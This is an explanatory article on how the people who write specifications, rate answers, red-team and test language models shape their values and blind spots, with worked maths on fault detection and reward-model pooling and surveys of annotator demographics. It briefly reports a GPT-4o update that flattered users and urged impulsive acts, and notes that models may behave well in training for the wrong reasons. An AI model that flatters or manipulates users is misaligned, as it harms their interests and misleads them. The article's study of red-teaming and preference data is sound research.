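# How unrepresentative developers, annotators and testers shape AI models' values and blind spots

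## The people who shape a language model before release

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give a model further training to make it an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude, and a fairly small number of people do that work. They write the model's rules, write and grade sample answers, use the model in their own jobs and try to make it misbehave. They may not resemble the target population, which is everyone who will use the model or feel its effects. Their checks can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and urged them towards impulsive acts. The company's own experts and a small sample of users tried the update before its release in April 2025, but the company had to withdraw it within days. Whether different people would have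 built a different model or caught more problems depends on what each group does.

### Turning a text predictor into an assistant

Engineers first train a base model only to predict what comes next in a vast collection of human writing. Given a question, the model produces text that would plausibly follow it in that collection, which might be an answer, another question or an insult. Millions of people unknowingly shaped the model by writing the original text, and a much smaller team of engineers decided what to keep.

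The company then writes a model specification, which states how the assistant should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text to the company's specification, any employee may comment on it, and people from many departments approve the final changes. OpenAI also surveyed over 1,000 people outside the company for *Collective alignment* (2025). Anthropic calls its specification a constitution. The title page of the current version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), lists five people by name and also credits "several Claude models" and many unnamed contributors.

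Next, writers produce examples of ideal answers, and engineers train the base model to imitate them. At OpenAI, people write some of the examples and existing models generate others. The model can copy a writer's habits of tone, length and caution from these examples.

Good answers are slow to write and much quicker to recognise, so developers also collect comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the method that puts the comparisons to use. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

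1. Annotators (also called raters), whom the developer pays for the work, look at two or more answers to the same prompt and rank them by some standard, such as which is less harmful.
2. Where several annotators have ranked the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. The resulting records are preference data.
3. Engineers use the preference data to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score, including answers that no person has ever read.
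4. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

A reward model trained on a limited number of human judgments can steer any number of conversations. The simplest kind gives each answer a single score, with no record of who preferred it. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one. The blunt reply gets the higher score, and training pushes the assistant towards bluntness for everyone, including users who would have agreed with the other 30. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but they still depend on whoever makes those comparisons.

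How much an annotator's own outlook shapes a model depends on how annotators are hired and instructed. Coyne contrasts two projects from 2022. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time. The team said it was aligning the model "to our preferences". Anthropic's researchers that year mostly let their crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not screen them for agreement. Replacing the annotators with different people would probably have mattered more in the Anthropic project, since OpenAI had hired and briefed its annotators to reproduce its researchers' judgment.

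Human raters supply only part of the reward. OpenAI combines signals about whether an answer is correct and safe, whether it fits the specification and whether users like it. Engineers choose how much each signal counts, so they also influence what the assistant ends up valuing.

### When a model does the rating

Developers increasingly have a language model do the ranking in the first step, a practice known as AI feedback. In the variant called Constitutional AI, the rating model judges answers against principles written by people. Developers use AI feedback partly to save money. Coyne reports that early studies found it as good as human feedback or better on standard tests, at a much lower price.

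Anthropic has the longest public record of using the technique. The principles it published in 2023 drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the company's own research, according to *Lecture 13* of the RLHF Book's course on these methods. They were instructions to a judge, beginning "Choose the response that is…", according to the newsletter Interconnects. With Claude 3, in 2024, Anthropic added "character training", in which Claude wrote several answers in keeping with a list of traits and then ranked them by how well they fitted those traits. In the company's description, reproduced in Willison (2024), researchers still checked closely how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

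The January 2026 constitution replaced the list of principles with a long essay that gives reasons. Anthropic treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. To produce training material, Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write conversations in which it might matter, write answers that fit its values, and rank possible answers.

When a model ranks responses against a written document, influence moves from many annotators to a few authors. If 100 annotators share the ranking equally, replacing one of them changes about 1 percent of the comparisons, whereas changing a sentence in the document can affect every comparison it applies to. Annotators' disagreements about what counts as harmful would also have left some trace in the preference data, but the document includes only what its writers agreed on. In Claude's case the primary author is Amanda Askell, a philosopher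 with degrees from Oxford and New York University and a former OpenAI researcher who joined the group that founded Anthropic. Valentine (2026) interviewed her about the work in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*

The people who write a model's constitution or specification do not fully determine its values. Words such as "honest" or "harmful" need interpreting, and, as Coyne points out, the rating model learns their meaning from the human writing on which engineers first trained it. The millions of anonymous people who produced that writing therefore have some influence too. Outside experts and earlier Claude models commented on the constitution before publication, though this gave them much less influence than deciding its content would have. Training a model on a specification also does not guarantee that the model will follow it. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from its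 own document, including that training cannot cover every situation and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

### Who looks for faults

Once a candidate model exists, a partly different set of people examines it. Employees may use it in their ordinary work before or alongside its release, a practice the software industry calls dogfooding. This reveals problems in the tasks those employees happen to have. OpenAI also asks experienced in-house model designers who know the specification thoroughly to spend long sessions with each new model, which it calls "vibe checks". They judge whether the model feels helpful and respectful in use, which involves a fair amount of taste.

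Red-teamers try to make the model misbehave so that the company can find and fix faults. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. Military and intelligence agencies later used red teams to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. They argue that the AI version is narrower because it mostly looks for flaws in a finished model and neglects how people will use the model and what surrounds it. OpenAI reserves red-teaming for its most advanced models and for products that bring new risks, and the tests that can block a release focus mainly on harm by malicious users.

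The last stage is an A/B test, in which some real users receive the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI compares aggregate data on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. The people who then weigh all the results and decide whether to release the model shape the outcome as surely as the testers do.

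### Values encoded and failures noticed

These groups affect which values training encodes in the model, meaning the dispositions it shows across many conversations, and which failures somebody notices before release. Each rating influences those values a little, so the overall make-up of the group matters. But one person may be enough to catch a failure, if they encounter it, recognise it and report it, and someone with power over the release listens.

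A group can therefore be good at representing the public's preferences but bad at finding faults, or the reverse. A thousand users picked at random for an A/B test are among the best judges of what tone the public likes. But each has only a few conversations, and the company sees little beyond their approval, so a fault that users enjoy looks like an improvement (trial users liked the April 2025 update). A dozen security specialists who can coax dangerous instructions out of a model in an afternoon are valuable red-teamers, but they would poorly represent the public's views on how an assistant should talk about marriage or God.

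Screening out raters who disagree with the researchers gives cleaner preference data, but it may also remove people who would have seen a problem that the others missed. Coyne describes a similar loss when developers treat minority judgments as noise and average them away.

### Four ways of being unrepresentative

The people who shape a language model can be unrepresentative of the target population in at least four ways, and fixing one may do nothing to fix the others.

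Demographic gaps, such as those in age, sex, race, income and disability, get the most attention. Coyne takes from standpoint epistemology, a branch of philosophy, the claim that people in a given position are best able to foresee how a decision will hurt them. If that is right, demographic gaps affect which harms get noticed.

A demographically balanced team can still have cultural or linguistic gaps. Even a team that mirrored the US census exactly would include few people who could tell whether an answer in Swahili was rude. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most red-teaming is still confined to English.

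The people who shape a model can also be unrepresentative in their worldview, which is often linked to profession. The same paper cites evidence that most red-teamers employed by AI companies know little of linguistics, history, law or ethics. Anthropic's constitution describes a company that considers AI possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in history and builds it anyway, as "a calculated bet". People of any age, sex or nationality could share this distinctive outlook. Critics have begun to focus on worldview in particular. Sibarium's (2026) article about the ethicists who work on Claude, published in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, puts a view about the nature of morality in its headline, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*.

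The easiest gap to overlook is the difference in how people use a model. Someone who asks an assistant for help with code all day will learn little about how it responds to a lonely person who talks to it for hours at night, even if the two are the same age and went to the same school. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus.

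### Representative, diverse or expert

The groups involved in the process need not all mirror the public. A representative sample matches the target population on the traits that matter for the question, while a diverse group contains a wide range of people in any proportions. A random sample of 100 people has about a 37 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. To make sure that group is included, a developer can use a quota sample, which recruits a set number of people from each group. A quota of one person in the 100 would match the group's share of the population, but one person can hardly speak for a whole group. A quota of 20 would give a fuller picture of the group's experience but make the overall sample unrepresentative. Experts are a separate case because developers choose them for what they know.

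Which of these a developer needs depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, they may supply evidence, or they may hold a kind of authority, like a small legislature, because they stand for the public. Annotators who check a medication dose are giving evidence about a fact, so the developer should want people who know about drugs. Judging whether a phrase offends gives evidence about a community's standards, which calls for a sample of that community. Coyne thinks a randomly chosen and representative group should decide whether an assistant takes sides in a political controversy, and that its verdict should bind the company.

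On the extension view, annotators are hired to apply the designers' judgment, so it is no fault if they resemble the designers. Critics who complain that the pool is unrepresentative are really objecting to the designers' claim to decide. Coyne also warns that a company may advertise its annotators' judgment as independent while keeping control, which makes the annotators seem responsible for bad outputs even though they never had the power to decide.

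### Other explanations for the same results

If an audit finds that a model leans towards one group's opinions, or a fault gets past every test, the make-up of the staff is one possible cause, but there are at least four others.

The lean may come from the pretraining data, the text the base model learned from. If the internet over-represents certain opinions, a model may express them before any annotator has seen its answers. With AI feedback, the same text influences the model a second time, because it shaped how the rating model understands words.

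A model's values and blind spots may come from the written instructions its annotators follow. If a company tells annotators to mark down swearing, those in Kansas and Kenya will both do so, and their backgrounds will explain very little of the result.

Technical choices also shape the model, including how the developer combines verdicts, how much weight it gives each reward signal, which tests exist and which of them can stop a release. A model may also apply a lesson from training more broadly than anyone intended. For example, Askell and colleagues suggest that a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations might teach a model that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

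Incentives could also shape a model's values and blind spots. Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that a commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out in Claude, and that competition and shortages of time and resources shape its work. Even a staff that perfectly represented humanity might release much the same model if it faced the same deadline and need for revenue.

Each of these causes depends partly on who works on the model, because people choose the data, write the instructions, set the weights and respond to the incentives. But the causes need different remedies. Hiring a broader pool of annotators will not correct a skew that comes from the instructions. To show that the annotators caused a skew, researchers have to change the annotators while keeping the data, the instructions and the training method the same.

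## What theory predicts when testers and raters come from a narrow group

Changing only the raters, or only the testers, is expensive in a real company, but researchers can do it in a mathematical model. They hold everything else fixed and calculate how the result depends on who takes part. The answer is valid only if the model's assumptions are, but it gives an idea of how large an effect to expect. Models of how people notice faults come from usability testing, in which researchers watch people use a product and record where they have trouble. Models of how values are encoded come from statistics and from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

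### How many testers it takes to find a fault

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, made two simplifying assumptions. Every tester has the same chance p of finding a given problem (the detection rate), and no tester's result depends on anyone else's. One tester then misses the problem with probability 1 − p, two testers both miss it with probability (1 − p)^2, and so on. The chance that at least one of n testers finds it is

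1 − (1 − p)^n

They fitted this curve to 11 studies of products such as office software and telephone banking and found an average detection rate of 0.31. At that rate, five testers find a problem about 84 percent of the time, and 15 testers more than 99 percent of the time. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, concluded that a company with money for 15 testers should run three rounds of five and fix what it finds after each round. This is the source of the popular rule that five users are enough.

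The rule depends heavily on the detection rate of 0.31. For one office package the estimate was 0.12, and at that rate five testers would find only 47 percent of the problems. Nielsen and Landauer list several things that change the rate, including the testing method, the skill of the people running the test, and whether the testers represent the product's actual users. They also point out that a user test finds a problem only if the tester runs into it and the researcher who is watching recognises it. Someone testing a language model usually does both jobs, so their detection rate will be low if they never type the kind of request that triggers the fault, or if they see the bad answer and find nothing wrong with it.

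A single average rate also makes testing look more thorough than it is. Suppose half of a model's faults have a detection rate of 0.5 and the other half have a rate of 0.02. The average is 0.26, and the formula with that average predicts that 20 testers will find over 99 percent of the faults. They will find about 67 percent, because they keep finding the same obvious faults and miss most of the obscure ones.

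### Faults that only one group meets

Caulton's *Relaxing the homogeneity assumption in usability testing* (2001) dropped the assumption that testers are interchangeable. *Is a Website or E-Learning Product Working Well?*, by Frick, Dodge and colleagues, reports that Caulton showed a company needs more testers to find the same number of problems when its users fall into distinct groups. Law and Hvannberg's *Analysis of Combinatorial User Effect in International Usability Tests* (2004) explains the distinction behind this result. People from several groups can run into a "shared" problem, but only members of one group can run into a "unique" one. If that group makes up a share s of the pool, a randomly chosen tester finds the unique problem with probability s × p, and the probability that at least one of n testers finds it becomes 1 − (1 − sp)^n.

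In a hypothetical case, an assistant misreads requests for help only when people write in a certain dialect. Each speaker of the dialect has a 30 percent chance of encountering the fault in one session. Speakers make up 10 percent of users but 1 percent of the company's staff.

| Who tests the assistant | Chance that one tester finds the fault | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people drawn at random from the users | 0.03 | 46% |
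| 20 people drawn at random from the staff | 0.003 | 6% |
| 5 recruited speakers of the dialect | 0.3 | 83% |
| Any number of staff, none of whom speaks the dialect | 0 | 0% |

The company would need about 594 testers from its staff, or 59 from its users, to match the five recruited speakers. A representative sample of users therefore needs far fewer testers than a sample of staff to find this fault, and a quota sample of speakers needs fewer still.

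Nielsen's article includes the same qualification, though the popular rule omits it. He wrote that the formula "only holds for comparable users" and recommended three or four testers from each distinct group. Quotas help most with rare groups. If a group makes up 10 percent of users, reserving five of 50 tester places for it raises the chance of finding a fault specific to that group only from 78 to 83 percent. If the group makes up 1 percent, the chance rises from 14 to 83 percent.

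Knowing whom to recruit is difficult. A company that has not found the fault may have no reason to think that dialect matters, and it cannot set a quota for every trait its users might have.

### How far small samples vary

Law and Hvannberg looked for unique problems in practice. They had 17 users, working in English, German, Icelandic or Slovenian, test a website for exchanging teaching materials. Apart from translation errors, the users ran into 88 problems, with an average detection rate of only 0.14, and 41 of the problems affected only one user each. Of the 23 severe problems, nine appeared in only one language group. This is weaker support for Caulton than it seems, because five of the nine came from a single person and would have seemed unique to one group however the researchers had divided the users. Law and Hvannberg warn that small groups exaggerate the effect.

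Even without distinct groups, what a small test finds depends heavily on who happens to be picked. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and then drew random sets from the 60 to see what a smaller test would have found. Some sets of five found 99 percent of the problems and others only 55 percent. The worst set of ten found 80 percent, and the worst set of 20 found 95 percent. These figures leave out any problem that none of the 60 met. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2013), in *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption*, note that other researchers cannot check Faulkner's result because the original data are not available. The US Food and Drug Administration drew on Faulkner's study in its 2011 draft guidance on testing medical devices, which recommended 15 users.

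Schmettow and colleagues (2013), in *With how many users should you test a medical infusion pump?*, tested a prototype drug-delivery device with 34 users and found problems more slowly than much of the earlier literature suggested. Results from small and moderate samples were unstable, partly because the users differed from one another. They advise repeatedly estimating how many problems remain and stopping when the estimate is low enough, rather than choosing the number of users in advance.

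A narrow team can make that kind of estimate too low. Nielsen and Landauer give a shortcut for two testers, which is that the more their findings overlap, the fewer problems probably remain. If each tester finds 20 faults and half of them are the same, the estimated total is 40, and about ten remain. If both find the same 20, the estimate is that none remain. But two engineers with the same training and habits might find the same 20 because neither would think of trying anything else (programmers do tend to make the same mistakes), so a less varied team appears to finish sooner.

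### How a reward model pools its raters

Most reward models turn preference data into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model each answer has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of zero between the scores of answers A and B means an even chance, a gap of 1 in A's favor means that raters choose A 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. Engineers look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. With only two answers, the fitted gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of choices that went to A.

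Suppose answer A tells a user what to do about a family quarrel and answer B only sets out the options. Raters in one group prefer A with probability 0.7, and raters in the other with probability 0.2. If the first group supplies 80 percent of the raters, the pooled rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, and the reward gap is ln(0.60 / 0.40) = +0.41. If the groups are equal in size, the pooled rate is 0.45 and the gap is −0.20, so the reward model scores B above A even though neither group's preferences have changed.

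Engineers then tune the main model to score highly without moving far from its earlier behaviour. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) writes this goal as the average reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where the divergence measures how far the model has moved and λ is the weight of the penalty for moving. The model that best meets this goal has its original odds of giving A rather than B multiplied by e^(gap/λ). If it started out giving A and B equally often, a λ of 0.1 turns pooled odds of 1.5 to 1 into 1.5^10 to 1, or about 58 to 1.

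| Share of raters from the first group | Pooled rate for A | Reward gap | How often the tuned model gives A (λ = 0.1) | How often the tuned model gives A (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | +0.41 | 98% | 60% |
| 65% | 0.525 | +0.10 | 73% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.475 | −0.10 | 27% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 0.45 | −0.20 | 12% | 45% |

The effect of changing the rater pool depends on its current mix. Near the tipping point of 60 percent, swapping one rater in ten moves the model from giving A about a quarter of the time to nearly three-quarters. The same swap between 90 and 100 percent would barely change the model's answers. The effect also depends on the weight λ, which engineers set for technical reasons. With a weight of 1, the model gives each answer about as often as raters prefer it, but with a weight of 0.1, it gives the answer favored by a modest majority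 almost every time. Even if an 80/20 pool matched the public exactly, a model tuned with the lower weight would almost never give the answer that most of the second group prefers.

If both groups lean the same way, changing the mix of raters cannot reverse the result. If 90 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other prefer A, every mixture gives a pooled rate between 0.6 and 0.9, so the reward gap stays positive. With a weight of 0.1, the tuned model then gives A at least 98 percent of the time. Raters' backgrounds can therefore reverse a model's behaviour only on questions where the groups lean opposite ways. On many requests, such as a sum or a train timetable, nearly everyone wants the same thing.

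When groups do disagree, a developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can correct the mix afterwards. If the users divide equally between the two groups but the raters divide 80/20, the developer can weight each rater in the larger group by 0.625 and each rater in the smaller group by 2.5. The pooled rate is then 0.45, which is correct for an equal split. Weighting reduces precision, so 1,000 raters weighted this way are about as informative as 640 drawn in the right proportions. If the pool has no members of a group, weighting cannot supply that group's judgment, just as no number of testers from outside the dialect group could find the fault that affected it.

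### What pooling leaves out

Even a perfectly representative pool of raters can produce a poor result, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's data, such as who the rater is. They proved that when raters compare randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of beating each of the others.

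They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the company's feedback teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 80 percent of the customers are well off and lose one unit of benefit from each mention, while the other 20 percent gain 20 units. Each mention would then benefit customers by 3.2 units on average, but they would vote against it by four to one. Raters who matched the customers exactly would vote the same way.

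Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling gives the same ranking as average benefit if raters differ only by random noise of the same kind for every answer. But they prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can recover the average benefit in every case, however many comparisons it has. Raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences to pull the result their way, a known weakness of the Borda count.

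Instructions can create hidden context too. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. Raters had judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful answer 52 percent of the time, and one trained only on the harmlessness half did so 4 percent of the time. A model trained on both halves did so 25 percent of the time. A version that gave each answer a range of possible scores, and marked down answers with a wide range, cut this to 13 percent and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. The conflict in this data came from the two sets of instructions, not from the raters' backgrounds.

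Gölz and colleagues use a training method's "distortion" to measure how much users can lose from pooling. Distortion is the worst-case value of the best average benefit any permitted model could give users, divided by the average benefit the method achieves. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and β measures how reliably users choose the answer worth more to them. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β). With β = 5 this bound is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee users more than about 40 percent of the average benefit they could have had.

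An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It drops scores and looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. RLHF can do far worse, as a construction by Gölz and colleagues shows. Suppose β = 5 and there are three possible answers. For 97 percent of users, the first is worth 1, the second 0.2 and the third nothing. The other 3 percent value only the third, which is worth 1 to them. Raters nearly always compare the second and third answers with the popular first one. Both usually lose, but the third wins slightly more often (3.6 percent of the time against 3.2 percent) because its few supporters choose it almost every time, so it gets a higher score than the second. If the base model hardly ever produces the first answer and the penalty stops training from changing that, RLHF pushes the model towards the third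 answer, which is worth 0.03 to the average user, compared with 0.19 for the second.

So pooling can favour a tiny minority over nearly everyone else, as well as the reverse. But this is a worst case, which arises only when the answers raters compare are very different from those the model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two sets match.

### Protecting the worst-off group

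Some researchers have tried to stop averaging altogether. In MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, engineers train a separate reward model for each group of raters and then tune the main model to raise the score of whichever group is doing worst. In the example of the family quarrel, if each group's two scores are centred on zero, this rule has the model give A and B equally often, whether the first group supplies half the raters or 99 percent of them. (Some such convention is necessary, because comparisons within a group do not fix how its scores line up with another group's.)

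In principle the groups' shares should no longer matter, but the method still has to learn what each group wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated one of the original experiments, in which a model writes film reviews for a majority that likes positive reviews and a minority that likes short ones. The minority's share of the data varied from 1 to 20 percent. The smaller the share, the worse the reviews served the minority, and the method served the two groups about equally well only when that share reached roughly 20 percent.

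The reason is that the bound on the error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. With 10,000 comparisons and a 1 percent minority, the minority's reward model is trained on only 100 of them, and its error bound is about ten times as large as the majority's. The 20 percent figure comes from one artificial task, and Mukherjee and colleagues were arguing for a rival method. Their theory suggests that the number of comparisons matters more than the share, so a developer could solve much of the problem by collecting extra comparisons from small groups. Their method uses everyone's data to learn the features that all groups care about, and the minority's data only to learn how much weight the minority gives to each. In their tests, its answers won up to 20 percent more often than those of MaxMin-RLHF. The method helps a group less when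 no other group shares its concerns.

### Does diversity trump ability?

Developers often have to choose between the most skilled testers and a more varied team. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page gave a mathematical argument for variety that became known by the slogan "diversity trumps ability".

They first simulated problem solvers searching for high values on a circle of two thousand points, each with a random value. Every solver has three step sizes between 1 and 12. It moves forward by one of its steps whenever that leads to a higher value, and stops when none of them does. In a team, each member starts where the last one stopped, until nobody can find a higher value. A team of ten solvers picked at random did better on average than a team of the ten who scored best alone, because the best solvers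 tended to have similar step sizes and to get stuck in the same places.

The theorem that followed shows that, under certain assumptions, a random team almost certainly beats a team of the best individuals. It assumes that no solver can always reach the best point alone, and that wherever a team gets stuck short of it, somebody in the population can improve on the team's position. One solver must also be better on average than all the others, and the teams must be large and drawn from a much larger pool.

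In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is close to trivial. In a large enough pool, the team of the "best" consists of copies of one solver, which all get stuck in the same places. The random team is big enough to include every kind of solver, so by assumption it never gets stuck. Thompson also found that the theorem as originally stated needs a further condition, and she objected to treating its mathematical objects as groups of people. When Grim and colleagues (2019) reran the simulation, they found that the advantage of random teams depended on how random the landscape was.

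Thompson's criticism seems right within its scope, and it matters for testing language models. There, the second assumption means that for every fault, the pool includes somebody who can find it. That is in doubt when a company draws its testers from its own staff. The theorem is also about different ways of searching, not race, sex or nationality. Two people of different nationalities who learned to test software on the same course may search in much the same way.

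Even without a theorem, a simple example shows that a weaker tester can add more to a team than a second strong one. Suppose a model has ten faults. Two excellent testers find the same seven, and a mediocre one finds only four, including the three the others miss. The two excellent testers together find seven faults, while one of them and the mediocre tester find all ten. How often real teams are like this is an empirical question.

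### Unknown numbers and disputed goals

The results of the worked examples depend on numbers that nobody has measured for most faults. The dialect example assumes that people outside the group have no chance of finding the fault. If each of them instead had a 2 percent chance, perhaps because an attentive tester tries out other people's ways of writing, twenty staff would find the fault 37 percent of the time instead of 6 percent, and matching the five recruited speakers would take 78 staff instead of 594. The case for recruiting particular groups therefore depends largely on how likely outsiders are to find the fault. The family quarrel example similarly assumes a gap of 0.5 between the two groups' preferences. If the preferences were 0.55 and 0.45, moving from an 80/20 pool to an equal one would change the pooled rate only from 0.53 to 0.50.

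The detection formula also leaves out what the company does after somebody notices a fault. The pooling models leave out the other reward signals, which can strengthen or cancel the raters' influence.

Other disagreements are about the purpose of the rater pool. Gölz and colleagues measure success by users' average benefit, while MaxMin-RLHF uses the benefit to the worst-off group. A model tuned for one measure may fail by the other, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either. Whether to give a smaller group of raters more weight also depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. There is little reason to do so if they only extend the designers' judgment, but there may be reason if they supply evidence or hold authority.

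## Surveys of who builds, labels and tests models, and what they value

The calculations above assume that each group's share of the raters or testers is known, but for most real models, nobody outside the company knows it. Between 2020 and 2024, a few research teams published surveys of the tens or hundreds of people who rated or attacked their models. The biggest developers now use far more people and publish much less about them. Pollsters have also compared the opinions of AI experts with those of the public, and found that the two groups disagree sharply on some questions and hardly at all on others.

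### Early counts of annotators and red-teamers

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early demonstration of RLHF, reports a voluntary, anonymous survey of 21 of the project's labellers. They varied in nationality, age and educational background, but were more likely to be White and American. The paper argues that labellers should include people from the groups a model will affect, especially for tasks where people may disagree about what it should do.

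Two years later OpenAI's labellers looked quite different. The company's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports a similar survey with 19 respondents. The team had 40 contractors, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Judging by the published percentages, 18 people gave a nationality: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree. Men and women were nearly equal in number.

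Because the other 22 contractors didn't answer, the American share of the team could have been anywhere from 8 to 63 percent. The ethnicity categories are also rough. The table has no entry for South Asians, and the just over half of respondents who chose "Southeast Asian" probably included the Bangladeshis.

OpenAI's team had more Filipinos than Americans, which differs from the common picture of Western annotators teaching Western values. But OpenAI had selected these people partly for their agreement with its own researchers, and at least 96 percent of the data was in English. The company said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech about, and took the answers into account. This is a simple way to look for knowledge of different communities, but it relies on applicants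 to judge their own competence.

Anthropic's red-teamers of the same period appear to have been much closer to the US population. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 324 crowdworkers in the United States who tried to get harmful answers out of several models. Only 115 filled in the demographic survey. Of those, 82 percent were White, compared with 76 percent of the country in Census figures. Nearly two-thirds had a college degree, about twice the national share. Nobody was under 25, and only two people were 65 or over. Only one respondent identified as Hispanic, compared with nearly one in five people nationally.

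Even if these figures are accurate for the team as a whole, they may not represent the people who did most of the work, because about 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not link workers' backgrounds to the kinds of attacks they tried or to how well those attacks worked.

*STAR* (2024), a later red-teaming project, describes its participants more fully, with separate tables for ethnicity, gender, age, disability and religion. Black people made up a larger share of its pool than of the US population. But all the participants lived in the United States, which the paper attributes to logistics.

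| Share of respondents | InstructGPT labellers (2022) | Anthropic red-teamers (2022) | *STAR* red-teamers and annotators (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 32% | 82% | 55% |
| Black | 11% | 9% | 24% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 16% | 1% | 13% |
| Asian | 53% Southeast Asian, 5% East Asian | 3% | 7% |
| Where they came from | At least ten nationalities | All in the US | All in the US |

(Respondents to the first and third surveys could choose more than one ethnicity.)

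The three pools differ from one another about as much as any of them differs from the US population, so "the typical annotator" is not a useful idea. But graduates are heavily over-represented in both pools with published figures on education.

### What companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual academic project that scores AI companies on how much they reveal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of 41 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The average fell partly because the set of companies changed and the test became harder, with 55 of the 100 questions replaced and others tightened. Some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to publish.

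The companies earned an average of 31 percent of the available points on data acquisition, which includes what they say about human annotators. IBM earned 100 percent, Anthropic 25 percent and OpenAI 8 percent. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none.

A company could get a perfect score on the index without reporting the age, sex, education, religion or politics of the people who produce its data. The index has one question about these workers' conditions, which covers pay, protections and any country that is home to at least a quarter of them. The sample answer supplied to companies describes an in-house team in the US earning 20 dollars an hour and contractors in Kenya earning 15,000 shillings a month. An answer with that level of detail would earn the point.

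The two companies that published the 2022 surveys now disclose less. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index's file on the company's o3 model, lists the sources of new human-made data as "Not disclosed", along with the instructions OpenAI gave the people who made it and their pay, location and protections. OpenAI prepared its own submission to the index that year, so the researchers did not simply fail to find the information. OpenAI's more recent summary of GPT-5.2's training data under the EU's AI Act includes "human-generated text", a label that could cover almost anyone's writing.

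Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a technical document published with the model in 2025, mentions "data-labeling services and paid contractors", and Anthropic also used data it had generated internally. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company treats further details about its suppliers as proprietary. It publishes standards for crowdworkers' well-being but not their pay. Stanford's researchers gave no credit for the annotator instructions in Anthropic's older papers, because nobody outside the company could tell whether they were still in use. The demographic surveys of 2022 call for the same caution, since they describe small past projects and may not describe today's annotators.

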